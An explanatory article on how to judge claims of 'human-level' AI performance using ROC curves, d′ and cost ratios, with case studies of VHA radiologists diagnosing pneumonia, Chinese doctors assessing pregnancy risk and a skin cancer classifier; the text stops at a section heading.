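# Declaring human-level performance when AI systems and people make different error tradeoffs

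## Error rates, thresholds and ROC curves

Researchers often describe an AI system as having reached or exceeded "human-level" performance. The task is often a yes-or-no question: whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, whether a defendant released on bail will fail to return to court, or whether software wrote an essay. People and AI systems can both miss true cases or raise false alarms, and accepting more false alarms means missing fewer true cases. An AI system usually gives each case a score, and its developers set the threshold above which a case counts as a yes, so they can change the balance of errors by moving the threshold. A radiologist or a bail judge gives only a yes or no, which already reflects a balance between the two errors, and their colleagues may strike a different one. A fair comparison has to separate how well each side tells cases apart from which errors each side prefers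 to make, and the tools for doing this are older than modern AI.

### Two kinds of error

*Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) works through a made-up diagnostic test, Test A, on 1,200 patients, 200 of whom have the disease.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Non-cases | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 140 out of 200, or 0.70. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 900 out of 1,000, or 0.90. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.10. Prevalence is the share of true cases among everyone judged, here 17%.

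Test A's accuracy, the share of all cases it decides correctly, is 87%. Metz then compares it with a Test B that flags only 80 of the true cases and 40 of the non-cases. Test B's sensitivity is 0.40, its specificity is 0.96, and its accuracy is also 87%. It misses 60 more sick people and falsely alarms 60 fewer healthy ones, but the accuracy is the same because both kinds of error count equally. Accuracy also changes with prevalence. If 60% of the patients had the disease, Test A's accuracy would drop to 78% and Test B's to 62%, even though neither test had changed. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example from pre-pregnancy checkups in the Chinese province of Henan. Doctors' warnings of high risk predicted birth defects with about 80% accuracy. Fewer than 5% of births were abnormal, so calling every pregnancy low-risk would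 have been more than 95% accurate without identifying a single abnormal birth.

Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because each is calculated from one group only. But an AI system can have higher sensitivity than a person and lower specificity, so the two measures don't always show which is better.

### Thresholds, and the curve they trace

Most tests need a cut-off to turn a reading into a yes or no. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with pressure inside the eye, which tends to be high in people with glaucoma. In its simplified example, healthy eyes range from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who flags every eye at 30 or above misses some glaucoma and wrongly flags some healthy eyes. Lowering the cut-off to 20 catches more glaucoma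 but wrongly flags more healthy eyes. The cut-off is called the threshold, and the sensitivity and specificity it produces are together called an operating point.

An AI score works the same way. Suppose a system scores ten X-rays. The five that show disease get 95, 85, 70, 55 and 30, and the five healthy ones get 75, 45, 35, 20 and 10. Here is what happens at four possible thresholds:

| Flag scores of at least | Diseased flagged | Healthy flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
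|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The ROC curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nothing, to the top right corner, where the system flags everything. The curve has visible steps when there are only ten cases and looks smooth when there are thousands. A perfect scorer's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top, while random guessing gives the diagonal. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", which Metz explains by noting that whoever receives the test's information can operate at any point on the curve by choosing a threshold.

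AUC is the area under this curve, as a share of the whole square. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen true case scores above a randomly chosen non-case. The ten X-rays make 25 pairs of one diseased and one healthy image, and the diseased image has the higher score in 20 of them, so the AUC is 0.80. AUC depends only on the order of the scores and doesn't indicate which threshold anyone will use.

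A radiologist who reports only "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" supplies one operating point, which is not enough to draw an ROC curve. Metz notes that the radiologist could supply more points by rereading the same images with different degrees of suspicion, but this is too laborious to be practical. Experimental psychologists found a quicker method, in which the reader rates each image from 1 (almost definitely negative) to 5 (almost definitely positive) and each rating is treated as a possible threshold. In Metz's simulated data, with 50 true cases and 60 non-cases, counting only 5s as positive gives a false positive rate of 0.02 and a sensitivity of 0.44. Counting 4s as well gives 0.05 and 0.68, adding 3s gives 0.18 and 0.78, and adding 2s gives 0.50 and 0.90.

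Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, object that studies asking radiologists for a score out of 100 measure something they never do in the clinic, where they report a lung nodule as present or absent. The choice of measure can also affect the result. Mallett, Halligan and colleagues (2014), in *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, had ten readers (people who judge the cases in a study) look for polyps in 107 bowel scans, and found that sensitivity and specificity could lead to different conclusions about the same reader than AUC from confidence scores.

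### Signal detection theory

With only a single point from a yes/no reader, separating skill from caution requires a model. The standard model came from radar, where operators had to decide whether a flicker on the screen was an aircraft or noise. Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall developed the mathematics of ideal detectors, and Spike Tanner, John Swets and David Green applied it to human perception, especially hearing. Lusted introduced ROC analysis to radiology in 1971, according to *Experimental system for measurement of radiologists' performance by visual search task*.

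The model supposes that every case produces some amount of evidence, a number on a single scale. Among non-cases these numbers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Among true cases they follow a bell curve of the same width, shifted to the right by a distance called d′ ("d-prime"). The judge flags everything above a threshold t. Write z(p) for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The share of non-cases above the threshold then gives z(false positive rate) = −t, and the share of true cases above it gives z(sensitivity) = d′ − t. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

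d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

This is discriminability, how far apart the two groups are for this judge. The other combination recovers the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves:

c = −½ [z(sensitivity) + z(false positive rate)]

This is the criterion. A positive c means the judge is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means the judge flags readily.

A strict reader with a false positive rate of 0.16 and a sensitivity of 0.84 has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2 and a c of 0. A lenient reader with a false positive rate of 0.50 and a sensitivity of 0.98 also has a d′ of about 2, since z(0.98) is about 2 and z(0.50) is 0, but has a c of about −1. In a screening programme with 1,000 people and 50 true cases, the strict reader would miss 8 cases and raise 152 false alarms, while the lenient reader would miss 1 and raise 475. Their accuracies would be 84% and 52%,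 but on this model they are equally good at reading the images and differ only in how much suspicion they need before they act.

(Psychologists call d′ "sensitivity", which in medicine means the share of true cases flagged. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* avoids the word altogether for this reason.)

Swets and colleagues imagine a mammogram reader with a false positive rate of 0.20 and a sensitivity of 0.80, and a second point at 0.50 and 0.95. They note that without a curve, nobody can know whether the two points represent different accuracies or one accuracy at two thresholds. The formulas give d′ values of 1.68 and 1.64, so under the model the points lie on practically the same curve. Metz's Test A has a d′ of 1.81 and Test B has 1.50, so A is the better test.

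That second verdict depends on the model, though. If the evidence from non-cases varied about 1.7 times as widely as the evidence from true cases, a single curve would pass through both of Metz's points. Metz allows for unequal widths, and says that curves of this more general family fit a lot of experimental data well even though nobody can prove the underlying model right. The widths can't be estimated from one point per reader, so a study that treats them as equal is making an assumption.

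The model also assumes that the judge keeps the threshold constant. Someone with a true d′ of 2 who judges half the cases at the lenient threshold (t = 0) and the other half at a very strict one (t = 2) has a false positive rate of 0.26 and a sensitivity of 0.74. Putting these rates into the formula gives a d′ of 1.3. Metz thinks this loss should count against the judge, since inconsistency is part of performance. But averaging the rates of several readers with different thresholds produces the same kind of drop, even if each reader is consistent.

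In practice, readers usually differ in both discrimination and threshold. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compares six examiners, two of whom were worse at telling benign from malignant growths and also readier to call a growth malignant. Either difference can lower specificity, so specificity alone would not have shown which was responsible.

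### Below, on or above the curve

One operating point Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both kinds of error and better on one. Anyone who dislikes both kinds of error will prefer the dominating point, however bad they think a missed case is compared with a false alarm, so this is the only comparison that needs no value judgment.

Suppose an AI system has an ROC curve with d′ = 2, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.92, and a reader has a false positive rate of 0.20 and a sensitivity of 0.70. The system's sensitivity is 0.88 at the reader's false positive rate, and its false positive rate is 0.07 at the reader's sensitivity. Every point on the curve between those two is better than the reader on both measures, for example the one with a false positive rate of 0.10 and a sensitivity of 0.76. A stretch of the curve dominates any point below it in the same way.

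No threshold lets the system match a reader above the curve on both errors. For example, a reader with a false positive rate of 0.10 and a sensitivity of 0.85 dominates the part of the curve with false positive rates from 0.10 to 0.17. A reader on the curve has the same error rates as the system at one threshold, and neither dominates the other at any threshold.

Only thresholds within that stretch of the curve dominate the reader. If the developers ship the system with a threshold that gives a false positive rate of 0.50 and a sensitivity of 0.98, it doesn't dominate the reader at 0.20 and 0.70, because it misses fewer cases but raises far more false alarms. A curve that passes above a human point proves that a dominating threshold exists, but not that anyone chose it before seeing the results.

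A point below the curve does not show that the person knows less than the machine. Feng and colleagues warn against this reading, which they find common in the medical AI literature. A doctor with the same knowledge as the machine can land below its curve by using different thresholds for different patients. In their example, doctors hesitate to label older couples high-risk because a wrong warning could take away a couple's last chance of conceiving. Doctors can also land above the curve, because they see and hear things about a patient that are not in the data set. In economic terms, the ROC curve is the frontier of what a person's skill makes possible, and the person's preferences determine which point on it they choose (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019, *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*).

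The points and the curves are also estimates. With 50 true cases, a measured sensitivity of 0.84 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a reader whose measured point falls just below the curve may not actually be below it. Metz points out that a curve depends on how sick the patients are, since early disease is harder to see than advanced disease, but not on how many of them are sick. So human and machine results from different sets of patients can't simply be plotted on one graph.

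### What a missed case is worth

When neither side dominates, choosing between them means saying how bad each error is. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much worse it is to flag a non-case than to leave it alone, and C_FN the cost of a missed case. If a case has probability p of being a true one, flagging it carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone carries p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

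p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The best threshold depends only on the cost ratio, C_FN divided by C_FP, which is the number of false alarms judged as bad as one missed case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that this holds for any sensible table of costs with two outcomes, and adds that the costs can be wasted time or the severity of an illness as well as money. Swets and colleagues discuss flagging a mammogram when the probability of cancer passes 5%, or alternatively 2%. By the rule, these thresholds correspond to cost ratios of 19 and 49. Using plain accuracy amounts to setting the ratio at 1 and the threshold at 50%, usually without anyone having chosen those values.

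The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a reader's behaviour the values that would justify it. Suppose 5% of the people seen by the strict and lenient readers are true cases. At the strict reader's threshold, the evidence is equally likely to come from either group, so the probability of disease is 5% and the implied cost ratio is 19. At the lenient reader's threshold, the evidence is about 7.4 times likelier to come from a healthy person, so the probability is 0.7% and the implied ratio is about 140. In a study where half the images show disease, which researchers often arrange to get enough true cases, the same thresholds imply ratios of 1 and 7.4. A threshold that makes sense in a clinic can therefore look careless in the laboratory, or the other way round, and a reader who adjusts to the laboratory is no longer showing clinical behaviour.

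Feng and colleagues say that researchers draw the whole curve because the relative weight of each kind of error is subjective and there's no consensus on it. That is a fair reason to publish a curve, but a hospital still has to choose a point on it. One way to score that choice is net benefit, which weights false positives by a stated ratio and subtracts them from true positives.

### What "human-level" may stand for

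Five different claims are called "human-level performance", and the same results can support some and refute others. In this invented example, the AI system again has d′ = 2 and is compared with five readers. The last column gives the range of the system's false positive rates over which it dominates each reader.

| | False positive rate | Sensitivity | System's sensitivity at the same false positive rate | Where the system dominates |
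|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Reader 2 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.72 | nowhere |
| Reader 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.07 to 0.10 |
| Reader 4 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.12 to 0.16 |
| Reader 5 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.20 to 0.30 |

The system is better than the average person. The average of the five human points is a false positive rate of 0.14 and a sensitivity of 0.76, and the system reaches a sensitivity of 0.82 at the same false positive rate. However, this is an easy standard to meet, because averaging lowers the human point.

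Four of the five readers lie below the system's ROC curve, so a paper could report that the system is better than most people. That claim would compare each of the four with the system at a different threshold, because the threshold ranges in the last column don't overlap. A system in use has a single threshold, and at any one threshold it dominates at most one reader.

A third claim is that the system has a larger AUC. The readers gave only yes/no answers, so they have no measured AUC, but their average d′ of 1.9 corresponds to an AUC of 0.91 under the equal-width model, compared with 0.92 for the system. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) makes a similar comparison on a set of mammograms, where the radiologists' AUC was 0.934 and the AI's curve lay well above theirs. The gap was so wide that when the AI cleared the least suspicious cases, flagged the most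 suspicious ones and left the rest to radiologists, the combination did better than the radiologists alone but worse than the AI alone. AUC is a weaker guide when the gap is small. Two curves can cross, and the one with the larger area is then worse at some false positive rates, possibly the ones a clinic would use.

The fourth claim, dominance at one preset threshold, is the strictest. Suppose the developers preset a threshold that gives a sensitivity of 0.93 and a false positive rate of 0.31. The system then dominates none of the five readers, because both its sensitivity and its false positive rate are higher than any of theirs. Similar results appear in practice under gentler descriptions. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026) reports that an AI system had higher sensitivity than radiologists and a slightly higher false positive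 rate, and concludes that it closely matched the senior ones. The system matched them in accuracy, but whether it serves expectant parents equally well depends on how a false alarm about a cleft affects those parents.

The last claim is that the system produces better outcomes when a missed case counts as a stated number of false alarms. It is the only claim that establishes whether the system is preferable at its preset threshold. Among 1,000 people with 50 true cases, the average reader in the table would miss 12 cases and raise 133 false alarms. The system at its preset threshold would miss 3 or 4 and raise 295 false alarms. The system does better only if a missed case is worse than about 19 false alarms.

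## Pneumonia diagnoses in US veterans' hospitals: why doctors' results scatter

Beam, Layde and Sullivan (1996), in *Variability in the interpretation of screening mammograms by US radiologists*, had 108 radiologists from 50 centres read the same 79 mammograms and reported variation in how well they detected cancer. Scatter like this can come from skill, if some readers are better at telling sick people from healthy ones, or from caution, if some flag at a lower level of suspicion. It can also come from chance, which affects the measured rates of anyone who sees only a few true cases. All three can produce much the same cloud of points on an ROC plot. Chan and fellow economists found a way to separate skill from caution in hospital records.

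### What the hospitals recorded

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) provides health care to US military veterans. Its emergency departments usually give each chest X-ray to whichever radiologist is on call, so a patient's radiologist depends mainly on when and where the patient arrives. Chan and colleagues collected 5.5 million chest X-rays taken at 104 sites between 1999 and 2015. After dropping repeat X-rays and incomplete records, they had 4.66 million cases read by 3,199 radiologists.

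They calculated two rates for each radiologist. The diagnosis rate is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia around the time of the X-ray. The miss rate is the share who left without a pneumonia diagnosis and then received one within the next 10 days. Both are shares of all the radiologist's patients, including the healthy ones.

The records show missed cases but not false alarms. Patients with untreated pneumonia tend to get worse and come back, but if a patient takes antibiotics and recovers, it's often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia. The economists excluded the roughly one third of X-rays taken for reasons unrelated to pneumonia, such as a suspected broken rib, and allowed for some pneumonia that developed only after the X-ray.

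The radiologists differed a lot in how often they diagnosed pneumonia and how often they missed it. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed pneumonia from 0.2% to 1.8%.

### Why the radiologists can't share one curve

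Random assignment makes it possible to work out the false alarms. If every radiologist sees a random selection of patients, the same share S of each one's patients has pneumonia. A radiologist with diagnosis rate P and miss rate M has correctly diagnosed S − M of their patients, and the rest of their diagnoses are false alarms. This gives:

sensitivity = 1 − M / S

false positive rate = (P − S + M) / (1 − S)

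Chan and colleagues estimate that S is 5.1%. Here are two invented radiologists whose rates fall within the range they observed:

| | Diagnosis rate | Miss rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 9% | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Radiologist B | 12% | 1.5% | 0.71 | 0.09 |

B diagnoses more patients than A and also misses more, so B has a lower sensitivity and a higher false positive rate. Lowering the threshold can't reduce either rate, so ROC curves never slope downwards and no single curve passes through both points. A different estimate of S would change the rates, but B's sensitivity would still be lower and its false positive rate higher.

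The same reasoning gives a test for the whole group. Suppose two radiologists see similar patients and rank them in the same order, but one diagnoses 100 more. Those 100 extra patients include between 0 and 100 true cases, so that radiologist must miss between 0 and 100 fewer. Chan and colleagues instead found that radiologists missed about 29 more cases for every 100 extra diagnoses, with a standard error of 3.

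This slope is unlikely to be due to chance. A radiologist who happened to get many very ill patients would diagnose more pneumonia and miss more cases, which could create a false link between the two rates. To avoid this, for each patient the economists used only the radiologist's other patients to measure how readily that radiologist diagnosed pneumonia.

The result also raises a problem for a popular research method. Economists often estimate the effect of a decision by comparing people who were randomly assigned to strict and lenient decision-makers, such as judges, and they usually assume that the decision-makers rank cases in the same order. Using this method on the radiologists would lead to the absurd conclusion that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to come back with untreated pneumonia. The usual checks did not reveal the problem. They test whether decision-makers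 who are stricter overall are also stricter within each subgroup of patients, and the radiologists passed in all eight subgroups.

### What it means to be more skilled

Chan and colleagues take their definition of skill from the statistician David Blackwell. One radiologist is more skilled than another if their impressions of the X-rays would support better decisions on average, no matter how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Equivalently, the less skilled radiologist's impressions are like the more skilled one's with random noise added.

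Under the noise condition, the more skilled radiologist could imitate the less skilled one by adding noise to their own judgment, for example by rolling dice before deciding. They can therefore reach every point on the other's ROC curve, so their own curve lies on or above it everywhere. Conversely, if one radiologist's curve lies above another's everywhere, that radiologist is more skilled.

This definition can't rank some pairs of readers. One might be better at recognising healthy lungs and the other at recognising diseased ones, so their curves could cross and the better choice would depend on the cost ratio. Comparing AUCs would still rank them. Comparing d′ always ranks two readers, but only because its equal-width model doesn't allow curves to cross.

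### Why a less skilled radiologist may be right to flag more

To measure skill and caution, Chan and colleagues use a more specific model. They assume that patients' underlying levels of disease follow a bell curve, and that the top 5.1% have pneumonia. Each radiologist sees a blurred version of a patient's level. Skill is the correlation between the blurred version and the real one, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Each radiologist then chooses the threshold for diagnosing pneumonia that minimises the total harm from their errors, given how much worse they consider a missed case than an unnecessary diagnosis.

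The average skill was 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist weighted a missed case 6.71 times as heavily as an unnecessary diagnosis, with a range from 5.60 to 7.91. A radiologist using the average weight would diagnose pneumonia once its probability passed 13%. The standard error of the average weight is about 1.7, so the true average could plausibly be from about 3 to 10.

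The following table applies their formula to two radiologists who both use a ratio of 6.71. Each row covers 1,000 patients, 51 of whom have pneumonia.

| | Diagnosed | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0.93, own best threshold | 95 | 5 | 49 |
| Skill 0.76, own best threshold | 118 | 15 | 82 |
| Skill 0.76, made to diagnose only 95 | 95 | 19 | 62 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses 23 more people and still misses three times as many cases. Both radiologists have the same values and do the best they can with what they see, so the higher diagnosis rate doesn't mean that the less skilled one worries more about missing pneumonia or is careless about prescribing antibiotics. Because the less skilled radiologist's impressions are less accurate, patients who look fairly healthy to that radiologist are more likely to have pneumonia than patients who look fairly healthy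 to the other. When missed cases do serious harm, it makes sense to diagnose some of those patients as well.

The last row shows what would happen if a hospital made the less skilled radiologist diagnose as few people as the more skilled one. There would be about 20 fewer false alarms but 3.3 more missed cases. At a ratio of 6.71, those missed cases are as bad as 22 false alarms, so the change would do slightly more harm than good.

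This pattern doesn't hold at every level of skill. A radiologist with a skill of 0 would know only that 5.1% of patients have pneumonia. Since that is below 13%, the best choice would be to diagnose nobody. As skill increases from 0, the best threshold first falls and then rises, and the large majority of radiologists are in the range where it rises.

Chan and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the radiologists were more alike. Giving all of them the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving them all the same cost ratio reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. Differences in caution therefore affect how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia but explain almost none of the variation in how often they miss it.

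They also simulated several policies and scored them on a scale where 0 is the current situation and 1 is a world without errors. Raising the least skilled quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile scored 0.06. Having two radiologists combine their impressions of each X-ray scored 0.35, although this is an upper limit because it assumes that the two readers' errors are unrelated. Imposing one threshold on everyone scored −0.002. In *The role of diagnostic skill*, a plain-language summary in Microeconomic Insights, they write that a fixed threshold would make outcomes worse. But the standard error of that score is 0.015, so the evidence only supports the claim that a fixed threshold wouldn't help much.

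### What happens if the assumptions fail

The argument against a shared curve depends on patients being randomly assigned to radiologists. As the economists explain in Microeconomic Insights, a radiologist with sicker patients than their colleagues can have both a higher diagnosis rate and a higher miss rate without being less skilled.

They tested for this using 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These characteristics strongly predicted which patients got a pneumonia diagnosis (an F-statistic of 608) but only weakly predicted how readily the assigned radiologist diagnosed pneumonia (an F-statistic of 2.3). The small imbalance was still statistically significant, so they repeated the analysis at the 44 sites where patients' ages didn't differ detectably between radiologists. The slope there was steeper, at 34 extra misses per 100 extra diagnoses. They also divided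 the characteristics into ten groups and tried all 1,024 combinations of those groups as controls, and the slope never came close to zero. Hidden differences between patients could still explain the slope, but only if they were large and mostly unrelated to the recorded characteristics.

The miss rate is also imperfect, because a missed pneumonia counts only if the patient returns to a VHA facility and gets the right diagnosis there. If some radiologists' patients were more likely to go elsewhere, those radiologists' measured miss rates would be too low. The pattern held when the economists looked only at veterans who got most of their care from the VHA, and when they counted misses only among patients with a high predicted chance of hospital admission.

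The figures of 6.71, 39% and 78% depend on further assumptions, including the bell curves and the assumption that radiologists know how skilled they are. The second is questionable. A radiologist who overestimates their own skill will usually set too strict a threshold for diagnosing pneumonia, and their records will look like those of someone who worries less about missed cases. When Chan and colleagues assumed that every radiologist had the same ratio of 6.71 and worked out what each must believe about their own skill, they found that the less skilled radiologists tended to overestimate themselves. The range from 5.60 to 7.91 could therefore partly reflect mistaken self-assessments rather than different values.

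"Skill" also includes communication, not just reading images. The treating physician and the radiologist make the diagnosis together, so a radiologist who sees the pneumonia but writes an unclear report counts as less skilled. The more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports and wrote shorter ones, which suggests that the model's measure of skill partly reflects effort and clear communication.

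### How much one doctor's results can tell

The slope is based on millions of patients, far more than any single radiologist's point. The median radiologist in the study read 507 X-rays, which would include only about 17 patients with pneumonia. Nearly a fifth of the radiologists had so few recorded misses that their calculated sensitivity was above 100%, so the economists capped it.

*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) centres on this uncertainty. It uses data from a Chinese programme that offers free checkups to couples planning a pregnancy. The data include whether doctors considered each pregnancy risky and whether the birth was normal. Feng, Hong and colleagues trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, to predict abnormal births. They compared it with the 584 doctors who had each assessed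 more than 300 couples.

Neither the algorithm nor the doctors were very accurate. The algorithm had an AUC of 0.69, and the doctors together flagged 23% of the abnormal births and 21% of the normal ones. Individual doctors ranged from flagging almost no births to flagging almost all of them, and their false positive rates averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.23.

A doctor would land on or above the algorithm's curve if they correctly used all the recorded information, plus whatever they learned about a couple that isn't in the data, and applied the same threshold to every couple. In the Chinese data, only a small fraction of doctors landed there.

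Incentives complicate the comparison when a doctor uses different thresholds for different patients. Feng and colleagues show that if thresholds can vary without limit, even a doctor who knows every patient's exact risk can end up at any point below the ROC curve. In one of their examples, the doctor demands so much more certainty for high-risk patients that they flag only the lower-risk half, giving a sensitivity of 0.25 and a false positive rate of 0.75, much worse than guessing.

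The researchers therefore assume that each doctor applies one threshold to everyone. As evidence, they report that doctors who flag more couples don't have noticeably riskier patients. But that compares doctors with each other, so it can't show whether a single doctor uses different thresholds for different couples. A doctor might, for instance, be slower to warn older couples than younger ones. If habits like that are common, some of the doctors who fall below the curve judge risk as well as the algorithm does.

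Sampling error also scatters doctors' results. The median doctor had about 400 cases in the data used for the comparison. Around 5% of cases were abnormal, so a doctor's measured sensitivity depends on about 20 cases. If a doctor flagged 28% of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 8% to 48%. The false positive rate is much more precise because it depends on about 380 cases.

Ignoring this error can lead to bad replacements. Suppose a hospital replaces a doctor with the algorithm, set to match the doctor's measured false positive rate. That measurement will be too high about half the time, and the algorithm will then raise more false alarms than the doctor really did.

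### Deciding which doctors to replace

Feng and colleagues deal with sampling error using a Bayesian rule, which uses a doctor's record to estimate how likely different true error rates are. Each case belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the doctor flagged it and whether the birth was abnormal. From the counts in these groups, a computer generates many plausible values for the doctor's true sensitivity and false positive rate. These values vary widely if the doctor has few cases and cluster more closely as the number of cases grows.

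For each threshold on the algorithm's curve, the computer counts how many of the plausible values the algorithm would dominate. If the best threshold dominates at least 95% of them, the algorithm replaces the doctor and uses that threshold. For one example doctor the figure was 97%, so the algorithm replaced the doctor, while for another it was 32%, so the doctor stayed.

By this rule, the algorithm outperformed 269 of the 584 doctors, or 46.1%. The researchers chose the doctors and thresholds using 70% of the cases and measured the results on the other 30%. On those cases, the mix of algorithm and retained doctors raised sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.332, an increase of 46.6%, and reduced the false positive rate from 0.207 to 0.186, a decrease of 10.1%.

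In 1,000 pregnancies with 50 abnormal births, the doctors alone would flag 11 of the 50 and raise 196 false alarms. The mix would flag 17 and raise 176 false alarms, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds but still leaves two-thirds of the abnormal births unflagged.

The comparison also assumes that the doctor's warning had no effect on the birth outcome. If a warning led a couple to get treatment that prevented a problem, the warning would count as a false alarm, which would make the doctors look worse than they are.

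The figure of 46.1% depends on how much evidence the researchers required. Under a more conservative method, which required one stretch of the algorithm's curve to dominate a doctor's entire 95% confidence region, the algorithm replaced only 175 doctors. When the researchers instead had the algorithm replace every doctor unless there was strong evidence that the doctor was better, only 6 or 7 doctors stayed, depending on the exact test. For roughly 300 of the 584 doctors, the data don't show convincingly whether the doctor or the algorithm is better, so the decision depends on which one is the default.

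The algorithm was also significantly more likely to replace doctors with more patients, even though the number of patients was not significantly linked to how well the doctors performed. Feng and colleagues point out that the rule therefore favours junior doctors, who keep making decisions until they have seen enough patients for the evidence against them to build up. Doctors' quality seems to have played some part, since the algorithm replaced 51.2% of those who had worked only in township clinics and 39.8% of those who had worked only in county hospitals, which people in China generally consider better.

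Combining doctors and algorithms can produce better results than either alone, but only if enough doctors know something the algorithm doesn't. The researchers simulated 2,000 doctors, 750 of whom correctly used information that the algorithm lacked. When they kept the doctors who did well and replaced those who did badly with the algorithm, the combined result was above the algorithm's curve. They couldn't do this with the real doctors.

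When the algorithm replaced every real doctor, the combined result still fell below the algorithm's own curve. This happened because the rule gives each replaced doctor's patients a threshold suited to that doctor's record, and the combined result averages over those different thresholds.

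## Skin cancer: comparing an AI with the average dermatologist

The veterans' hospitals supplied records on millions of patients, but most comparisons between AI systems and doctors are much smaller. A few dozen doctors judge one or two hundred images, and the researchers plot each doctor's results as a point next to the AI's ROC curve. They usually average these points to represent a typical doctor. *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017), one of the most heavily cited papers on medical AI, averaged its dermatologists' points this way.

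### What the network and the dermatologists did

The researchers started with a convolutional neural network, a type of model widely used to recognise images, already trained on 1.28 million everyday photographs. They trained it further on about 129,000 pictures of skin lesions, covering 2,032 diseases. For each new picture, the network outputs probabilities for 757 groups of diseases. Adding up the probabilities of the malignant groups gives P, the probability that the lesion is cancer. Moving the threshold for P from 0 to 1 traces the network's ROC curve.

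Board-certified dermatologists looked at some of the same pictures. For each one they said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. There were three tests, and biopsies had already established the true diagnosis of every lesion:

| Test | Malignant | Benign | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or seborrheic keratosis (a harmless growth), photographs | 65 | 70 | 25 |
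| Melanoma or ordinary mole, photographs | 33 | 97 | 22 |
| Melanoma or ordinary mole, dermoscopy (images from a specialised instrument) | 71 | 40 | 21 |

A dermatologist may think that a mole is probably harmless and still want a biopsy, because missing a melanoma can be fatal. Marchetti, Codella and colleagues (2018), in *Results of the 2016 International Skin Imaging Collaboration International Symposium on Biomedical Imaging challenge*, asked eight dermatologists to classify the lesions in 100 dermoscopy images as benign or malignant and to decide whether to biopsy them. The dermatologists' average sensitivity was 82% and their specificity 59% when classifying lesions, compared with 89% and 47% when deciding on a biopsy. These pairs correspond to d′ values of 1.14 and 1.15, so the biopsy question made the dermatologists more cautious without changing how well they distinguished malignant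 lesions from benign ones.

Esteva and colleagues also asked whether each lesion was malignant or benign and got similar results, but they focused on the biopsy question because dermatologists make that decision in the clinic. Each dermatologist's point therefore reflects a judgment about how much risk justifies a biopsy. The researchers made no such judgment for the network. They reported its whole curve instead of choosing a threshold, with an AUC above 0.91 in each test.

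The mix of images may also have affected the dermatologists' thresholds. In the dermoscopy test, 64% of the lesions were malignant, compared with 9% of the 1,010 dermoscopy images in the full test set.

### Two descriptions of the result

Esteva and colleagues write in the abstract that the network performed "on par with all tested experts", and in the caption to the main figure that it "outperforms the average of the dermatologists". In the main text, they add that it outperforms any dermatologist whose point falls below its curve, "which most do".

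These claims differ, because if most of the dermatologists were below the curve and some were not, the network wasn't on par with all of them. There may also be no single threshold at which the network dominated every dermatologist below the curve. The photograph test had 33 melanomas, so the measured sensitivity of a dermatologist who truly catches 90% of melanomas has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Chance could therefore put some dermatologists on either side of the curve.

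The claim about the average rests on a separate calculation, in which the researchers averaged the dermatologists' sensitivities and their specificities and plotted the two averages as a single point. That point was below the network's curve in all three tests. When the question was whether the lesion was malignant or benign, the curve was about one standard deviation above the point.

### Why the average falls below the readers' own curve

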